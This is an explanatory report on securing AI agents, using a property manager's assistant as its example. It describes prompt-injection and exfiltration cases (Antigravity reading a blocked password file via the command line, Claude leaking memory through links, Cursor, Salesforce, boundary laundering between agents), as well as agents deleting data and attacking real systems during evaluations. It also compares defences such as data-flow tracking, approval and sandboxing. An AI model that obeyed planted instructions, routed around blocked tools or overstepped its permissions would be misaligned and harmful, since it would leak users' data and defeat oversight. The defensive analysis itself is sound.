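| Notes | If they hold text from strangers | If they hold tenants' details | If saving a note counts as a change |
| Script runner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message sender | No | No | Yes |
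| Payments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Door control | No | Yes | Yes |

The script runner has all three properties by itself, because a script can download a web page, open the tenancy records and upload them somewhere. An agent can also use it to get around limits on other tools. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which an attacker planted instructions on a web page for the agent to retrieve a file of passwords. Antigravity's file viewer blocked access to the file, so the agent read it through the command line.

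The notes are hard to label. In a commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blogger asks whether property C includes changes to the agent's internal state. If it does, the notes can have all three properties too, although nothing leaves the office through them.

Notes and web search are dangerous together. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used a similar pair of tools to steal personal details from Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. Claude remembered facts from earlier conversations and could open web pages. Anthropic had stopped it from composing web addresses, but it could still follow links on a page it had opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He read the name from the site's records and also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has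 since stopped Claude from following such links.

Without the notes and the script runner, the manager has five tools, none of which has all three properties alone. Six of the ten possible pairs have all three. These are the mailbox reader with any of the other four tools, and web search with either payments or door control. The mailbox reader and web search are the easiest pair to overlook because both are read-only, but page addresses can carry private data out.

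### Three ways to repair one pair

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to read the mailbox and answer messages. An attacker could email the assistant an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker's address. Meta uses a similar example and shows that removing any one of the three properties would stop the attack.

| Property removed | What the manager changes | What she gives up |
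|---|---|---|
| A | The mail service passes on messages only from known tenants, owners and contractors | Answers to people who want to rent a flat, and quotes from new contractors |
| B | The assistant gets a separate mailbox and address for public enquiries, and no tenant records | Help with repairs, arrears and anything else about existing tenants |
| C | The assistant writes drafts, and she sends them | Replies while she is busy or away |

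In practice, A is the hardest of the three to be sure of removing, because a known contractor may forward a stranger's text, a hacker may have taken over the contractor's account, or a tenant may be the attacker.

Removing B requires both hiding the tenant records from the assistant and giving the public mailbox an address that nobody would mistake for the manager's own. If the assistant still wrote from the office's main address, an injection could make it send tenants a convincing request for money.

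For C, Meta also allows an agent to send messages without review if they go only to trusted recipients. This would save the manager time, but a tenant she trusts with his own details shouldn't receive his neighbour's. Even sending messages to the user's own inbox may be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user without approval, and Willison reports that images in those emails could leak private data when the user opened the emails.

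Willison generally considers the ability to send data out the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. The mode leaves fewer ways for planted text to send data out, though such text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

The manager could combine two of the repairs. One assistant would answer public enquiries without access to tenant records, and another would read the tenants' mail but only write drafts. When an applicant became a tenant, the manager would have to copy his details across herself.

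An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access but no private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. The assistant could read reviews of plumbers first, and the harness could then disconnect every tool that sends or changes anything before connecting the mailbox. A malicious review might still distort the assistant's summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send anything out. The harness must not reconnect those tools later in the session, because the private data stays in the context until the session ends.

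### What the rule misses

Willison soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every combination of two properties as "safe", because an agent with only A and C can do harm without any private data. If the manager's assistant had only web search and the message sender, a malicious page could make it send abusive emails to the local council in the office's name.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

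Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule much stricter. If the office's email address counts as a sensitive system, the message sender has both B and C, and a seventh pair of the manager's tools has all three properties. Every pair that includes the mailbox reader or web search then needs supervision. In this office, the rule comes close to forbidding the assistant to read a stranger's text in any session where it can do something important without supervision. This is clear advice but hard to follow where most work arrives by email.

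The three remaining pairs satisfy the rule but can still go wrong. With only payments and door control, the assistant never reads a stranger's text, but it can still pay the wrong plumber or open the wrong flat. In the matched tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, invented facts, excessive privileges or false statements in an answer.

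A tool's labels also depend on its settings. Supabase recommends a read-only setting for its server, which stops an attacker from making the agent write stolen data into a support ticket that he can read. But if the agent also has a web tool, the attacker can use that to get the data out. Data that looks internal can also be untrusted. Security researchers used a public enquiry form to plant instructions in Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records. Salesforce's agent followed the instructions when an employee asked about that enquiry.

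The rule's largest exception lets an agent have all three properties if a person approves its actions. The agent's safety then depends on how carefully that person reviews them. Meta says a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also admits that some popular uses won't fit the rule easily, such as background work where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

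Meta meant the rule to apply only until injections can be reliably refused, so better models may eventually make it unnecessary. In a test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A separate automated check also reviewed the agent's actions during the test.

Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program that supposedly downloads files needed for the tests but actually steals data. Those instructions look like any other set-up guide, so it is hard to see how a check could recognise the attack. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios in commercial products. The property manager has assembled her own set of tools without any such check.

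### Following the data

The Rule of Two is based on which tools are in a session, not on what passes between them. If the assistant has both the mailbox reader and the payment tool, the rule doesn't distinguish between paying an account the manager has approved and paying one that a stranger supplied by email. *Data-flow tracking* can tell these payments apart by where the account details came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as tracking where information comes from, how it spreads and whether it may influence sensitive actions. Software outside the model labels each value with its source, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the value, and checks the label before any sensitive call.

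Suppose this software had been running when the fraudster emailed the office a false account number for the plumber:

1. The mailbox reader returns the email, and the software labels its contents untrusted.
2. The assistant saves the account number in its notes, and the label goes with it.
3. In April the assistant fills in a payment with that number, so the payment call also carries the label.
4. A policy forbids payments to untrusted account numbers, and the harness refuses the call.

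The fraud fails even if the model treats the email as true. But a genuine change of bank details would also fail until the manager called the plumber and marked the new account number as trusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. It gives data one label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. A confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of information, only people on both lists may read the result:

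**readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)**

If only the manager and a tenant may read an email, and only the manager and the flat's owner may read a contract, only the manager may read a summary of both. A policy can then stop the assistant from sending that summary to the tenant or the owner.

In a simple design, the whole context becomes untrusted once the model reads one stranger's email, and the policy blocks every consequential action after that. FIDES can avoid this by storing the email outside the context. The model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to another tool without reading the email. If the model needs something from the email, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date. The fixed format leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

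Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks got through, so the protection depends on good policies. Storing data outside the context also makes some tasks harder. Even without policy checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent. With the checks on and GPT-4o as the model, it completed 8% more than a basic design, presumably because fewer of its legitimate calls carried an untrusted label.

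CaMeL separates instructions from data more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before any outside data arrives. A second model, which can't call tools, processes the data. An instruction planted in that data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to several others, using five models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. On 112 separate industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points.

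Most of the failures happened because CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data. If the manager asks an ordinary agent to arrange whatever the tenant in flat 12 needs, it can read the tenant's email and then decide to call a plumber. CaMeL can call one only if its program already allowed for that.

The strongest models gained much less from CaMeL on this benchmark than the average model did. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since persistent attackers have beaten every leading model in other tests. A company with a strong model would therefore give up about 13 tasks in every hundred mainly to guard against attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

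These experiments also ran without any policies on the data. CaMeL could stop planted text from adding a payment, but if the program already included a payment to the plumber, planted text could still supply a false account number. Stopping that also requires a policy about payees.

Labels can also spread to calls that used nothing from the untrusted source, a problem called label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each call and keeps only their labels. In a test on recorded runs of a small model under attack, it removed more unnecessary labels than most alternatives. A policy based on the remaining labels still blocked all 34 harmful calls, but with so few calls, the true rate of missed harmful calls could be as high as about 8%.

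*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, adds that existing methods can slow agents considerably and that researchers still lack principled rules for when it is safe to relax a label.

### Combinations that nobody chose

A set of tools that passed review can become dangerous later. Suppose the manager gives an assistant only the mailbox reader, so it has A and B but not C. If an update then adds message forwarding, the assistant has all three properties, even though she hasn't connected anything new.

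OpenAI recommends treating such an update as a security change and blocking the new function until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed it. It also advises companies to keep an inventory of each tool's expected effects and to test tools together as well as alone. It warns, for example, about combining access to sensitive data with a way to send messages outside, or a command line with unrestricted network access. The manager could keep a similar inventory on one page, but she would have to check it after every update.

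A link between two other systems can also create a new combination. Companies often connect Zendesk, where customers ask for support, to Jira, where programmers track their work, so that a customer's message automatically becomes a task for a programmer. Willison describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used this link to attack Cursor, the programming tool. They sent a support request asking for help finding a "rotten apple" in the company's code, a disguised description of a secret access token. When a programmer asked Cursor to look at the task, the agent could find the token and send it to an outside website. The programmer had connected his agent only to Jira, an internal system, but anyone who could write to customer support could put text in Jira.

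An approved destination can also change owners. Salesforce allowed its agent's answers to load images only from listed addresses, but the registration of one had expired. The researchers who planted instructions through the enquiry form registered that address and received the customer data.

A second agent can complete a dangerous set of tools even if each agent is well protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague named Julie. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

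The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the hidden instruction as data. But the coordinator included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the data to Julie and the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

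Their solution is to split each request that one agent sends another into two parts. One contains instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and the other contains data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. With this split, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded. It lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

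The method works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes requests from only one other agent. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory. If the manager let her enquiries assistant and her tenants' assistant use the same notes, a stranger's instruction could pass from one to the other without either sending a request.

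## Which actions should wait for a person, and how well does approval work?

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent combine untrusted text, sensitive access and the power to act if a person approves its actions. Many of the other safeguards the property manager has considered, such as holding a large payment or a new contract, also require her approval. They protect her only if she refuses the right requests, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people approve many they should refuse. She can also oversee the assistant without approving every tool call.

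### Four forms of oversight

| Form of oversight | What the manager does | Suits | Fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each call | Allows or refuses a payment before it leaves | Rare, irreversible actions | Frequent or very fast actions |
| Approving a plan | Agrees to the steps of a repair before the assistant starts | Long jobs whose single steps are hard to judge | Jobs where later steps depend on what the agent finds |
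| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work and stops it if it goes wrong | Slow work with visible effects | Actions that finish before she can react |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the log or a sample of the results | Frequent, reversible actions | Irreversible actions and hidden errors |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) describes similar habits among 17 experienced developers, who set controls before the agent started, planned work with it, watched it and reviewed the results.

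An irreversible action should wait for approval because other checks may come too late. If the assistant offers a tenant a month's free rent, he will already have seen the offer when the manager reads the message that evening. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that runs a coding agent's command, shows the agent which files changed and leaves it to undo any damage. In 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a program, the agent undid changes in 66 runs, and the damage remained in 33 of the other 36. The system also can't take back a password that a command has already sent out.

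Frequent actions are better suited to later review. The manager could check a few dozen of the year's 10,000 searches and correct the assistant's instructions if she found a pattern. This works only for errors she can recognise in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that how much people can oversee depends on their workload and the evidence they have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors.

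Some actions are too fast for anyone to stop. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and Summer Yue had to run to her computer while her agent kept deleting emails. Fast actions need limits set in advance, such as a daily cap at the bank or an interlock on a machine.

If an action is hard to understand, a person's approval may offer very little protection. The manager can't read a 200-line script, but she could approve a plan in plain words, such as "sort the leases by flat and delete nothing". The harness would then have to enforce the plan, for example by denying the script permission to delete. She could also look at the result of a trial run on copies of the leases.

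A script that deletes files can be hard to read, run quickly and be impossible to undo. None of the four forms suits it well, so replacing it with a narrow tool would be better than adding a confirmation.

### Anthropic's study of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people oversee agents in everyday work. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It couldn't link calls from the same session, so its model Claude rated each call separately for risk and autonomy, on scales of 1 to 10, using the instructions and conversation around it. Anthropic then averaged the scores across groups of similar calls.

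According to these ratings:

- 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval;
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when a transcript contained a person's text that the agent was only analysing. The 73% is therefore not the share of calls that someone approved. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and some of the riskiest calls were probably safety tests. Customers may also have had safeguards that Claude couldn't see.

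Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. If a job takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about one job in three includes at least one irreversible action. Real calls aren't independent, but the example shows how irreversible actions can be a small share of calls and still occur in many jobs. The low share also means that a person who reviewed only the irreversible calls would see only about eight in every thousand, though something would have to identify those calls before they ran.

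People were less involved in complex tasks, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

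Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but most interruptions seem to be about steering the work. Among 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

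Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping helps only if it happens before the harmful step, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they read plans more closely, though they may simply have preferred another approach.

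A better test is to plant requests that people should refuse. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Two smaller experiments included requests that broke the user's instructions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

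| Experiment | People who saw ordinary requests | Bad requests they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 40.3% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers set up their tests differently. Anthropic's testers had no code of their own at risk and saw one dangerous request among many safe ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than ordinary work would. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also fairly harmless. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

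Anthropic published its result while making an automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, all three experiments suggest that the 80% catch rate assumed earlier for the manager's payment gate is optimistic. If she approved 40.3% of wrong payments, the expected loss would be $806 a year rather than $400, and at 86.4% it would be $1,728. She would probably do better than the testers, because the money is her own and she knows the plumber.

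Fatigue partly explains why people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even fresh testers approved about 83%, so reducing the number of requests wouldn't be enough.

Other people avoid the requests altogether. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than trust. Software that learned from a user's past approvals could therefore allow actions the user never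 really considered.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found similar behaviour in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave people simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. This tendency to rely too heavily on a machine is called *automation bias*. Hossain and colleagues cite later research on consent forms, which found that people also accept familiar-looking requests out of habit.

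Even careful reviewers can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work, ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found far more of the defects in some than in others.

Most of the standing rules in Yan's study left decisions for later. Some participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. These participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had no rules and decided on each action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this, and some participants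 joined after random assignment had ended.

### What a useful request shows

A request can look harmless when the evidence of harm is in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

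Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people using each.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
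| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain, because the 95% interval for that last step ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even the best version took twice as long as the short description, which is reasonable for 100 payments a year but not for 10,000 searches. It also let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps, as many as the log did.

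For the plumber's false bank details, the manager's request could change like this:

| Part of the request | Uninformative | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Run the payment tool?" | Pays $480 for a boiler repair |
| Target | "Invoice" | The plumber's invoice for flat 12 |
| Destination | "Plumber" | An account ending 4471, never paid before, taken from an email of 3 March |
| Way to undo it | Not shown | An instant transfer, which the bank may be unable to recover |

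The destination is the most useful line here because it gives her a reason to call the plumber. The harness should fill in these details from the tool call and its own records, because an assistant that has accepted the false number would describe the account as the plumber's. If the amount or account changes after she approves the payment, the harness has to get her approval again.

However, a clearer display can make reviewers overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface that helped people find agents' errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. They therefore recommend linking each statement in a request to the record that supports it, so the reviewer can check it.

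### Automated reviewers

Approval by a person was still common in April 2026, when *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found it in 15 of 21 agent products. Three widely used programming tools now offer an *automated reviewer*, a separate model that allows or blocks a call before it runs. In August, Anthropic began making its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. Anthropic announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow.

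Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Other calls go to the reviewer, which starts with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

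OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox and sends a reviewer only the requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration, based on use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven refused cases and asked the user in the other three. Cursor's reviewer can open a script to see what it does, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak). The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

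The published error rates depend heavily on who ran the test and what it contained.

| Reviewer | Who measured it | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | Anthropic | 52 real cases of overstepping; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, early version | *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study | 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
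| Claude Code, August 2026 | Anthropic, with a hired vendor | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI | Invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Not given |
| Cursor | Gomes and McPeak at Cursor | Ordinary use | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The independent study used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The reviewer never saw file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the actions. Of the dangerous actions it did see, it missed 70.3%. These tasks were unusually hard, but vague requests are common in offices too. If the manager asks the assistant to "tidy up the old leases", nobody can tell from her words whether it may delete any.

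The strongest evidence for automated reviewers comes from the comparison with Anthropic's paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. The testers stopped six that it missed, so requiring approval from the tired testers as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

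### When one model checks another

The main objection is that the reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent. Wang, Li and Tian argue that text that manipulates one of the two language models may also manipulate the other. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong calls. If its reviewer independently misses 10% of them, 100 get through. If the reviewer instead shares the agent's misreading in 300 of the 1,000 and misses 10% of the rest, 370 get through.

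Developers have tried to separate the two models by giving them different information. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer does see relevant tool outputs. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands.

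Hiding information from a reviewer can also make it miss problems. Claude Code's reviewer can't tell where a value came from, so it couldn't recognise that the account number given for the plumber was false. It would see that the manager had asked for the invoice to be paid and that the agent was paying an invoice. A reviewer that could read the assistant's notes might do no better, because the false number is listed there as the plumber's.

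Some evidence suggests that a reviewer and an agent can misread a request in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer mistook a request to "clean up" some proposed code for permission to overwrite the project's history, as the agent presumably had.

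A reviewer can also misjudge a command because its text doesn't show its effect. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and creates new ones. A separate file defines what "clean" does, so in another project the same command deletes the source code. Their system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated copy, gives the reviewer a short report of the effects, and then keeps or discards the result.

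Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 102 tasks with hidden harm and 102 matching tasks where the same command was harmless. With the effects report, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but they ran it with other companies' models, so that isn't the error rate of the product people use. CAPER can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it suits a file clean-up better than a bank transfer.

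Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that the reviewer sees an action only when the agent requests permission to cross a boundary, so the reviewer can miss harm done inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,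 training, authority and support.

These duties don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

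Article 14 doesn't classify agents' tools or specify which calls need approval. In the article, "tools" refers to the means by which people monitor a system and interpret its output. Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In most cases, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. A read-only assistant that assesses applicants' creditworthiness probably is high-risk, while one that arranges boiler repairs probably isn't, even if it can empty a bank account. The Act therefore does little to help the manager choose which tool calls to hold for approval.

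Anthropic opposes laws that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiments on approval support its point that approval may not make work safer when people barely read the requests.

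Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention. If the manager's office were in the EU and her assistant rejected rental applicants by itself, this rule could apply. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 says human involvement must be meaningful, so clicking "approve" on every rejection wouldn't be enough.

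## What can a sandbox contain, and what must be limited elsewhere?

Approval works only if the reviewer, whether a person or a model, judges each request correctly, whereas a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If a script can't open the tenancy records, it can't delete them, even if nobody recognised the script as dangerous. But a sandbox limits only the programs that run inside it, and five of the manager's seven tools do their work on other companies' computers.

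### The layers of a sandbox

The manager could restrict her script runner in several ways, and most sandboxes combine them.

A *file limit* sets which folders a program may read and which it may change. A script that can access only copies of the leases can't damage the originals. A *process limit* sets which other programs the script may start, inspect or stop, and how much memory and time it may use. This keeps a faulty script from freezing the computer and can keep any script away from the browser where the manager is logged in to the bank.

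A *network limit* sets which other computers a program may contact. The strictest setting allows none, while a looser one allows only approved addresses, often through a *proxy*, an intermediary that passes on permitted requests and blocks the rest.

A *container* combines these limits. It gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, as if it had a computer to itself. But all the containers on a machine share its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for files, memory or connections. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program escape its container and reach everything else on the machine.

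A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that took over that kernel would still control only the simulated computer. To get further, it would have to exploit another flaw in the software that runs the simulation.

| Layer | Tools it restrains | Cost in speed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File limits | Script runner, notes | Almost none | A script can't use a file that nobody thought to include |
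| Process limits | Script runner | Little, unless a job reaches its memory or time limit | Some scripts need a second program, for instance to turn scanned pages into text |
| Network limits | Script runner, and web search if it runs from the office | A small delay at the proxy | No new software or live data from unapproved sites |
| Container | Script runner | Usually slight, with a start-up time of about a second | Someone has to supply every program and file the job needs |
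| Virtual machine | Script runner, and any browser the agent controls | Usually slower to start, and it takes memory from other programs | As for a container, and the computer's own devices are harder to use |

A company that starts thousands of short jobs an hour would notice the overhead of virtual machines, but the manager who wants some leases sorted would not.

The mailbox reader, message sender, payments and door control are not in the table. The harness passes their calls to the mail service, the bank and the lock company, which carry them out on their own computers. A network limit in the office also does not affect web searches that run on the model company's servers.

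A job's results also have to leave the sandbox to be useful. If a script mixes up two tenants' leases and the manager replaces her originals with its output, her records will be wrong even though the sandbox worked as designed.

### Three open networks

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in their tests had attacked real computers or real people. They describe the incidents in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Incident Report* (AISI). All three organisations were measuring how well models can hack, and had reduced the usual safeguards to do so.

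| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that was open | An internal service that supplied software and was itself online | The internet, by mistake | The internet, on purpose |
| What the agents reached | Hugging Face, an application on another cloud platform, and OpenAI's own research systems | The systems of three organisations, with a fourth case disclosed later | A public software project and the people who maintain it |
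| What the developers changed | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised service should no longer open the internet | No internet by default, a check before every test, and a monitor that can block a call | Finer network controls, internet access only with a stated reason, and live monitoring |

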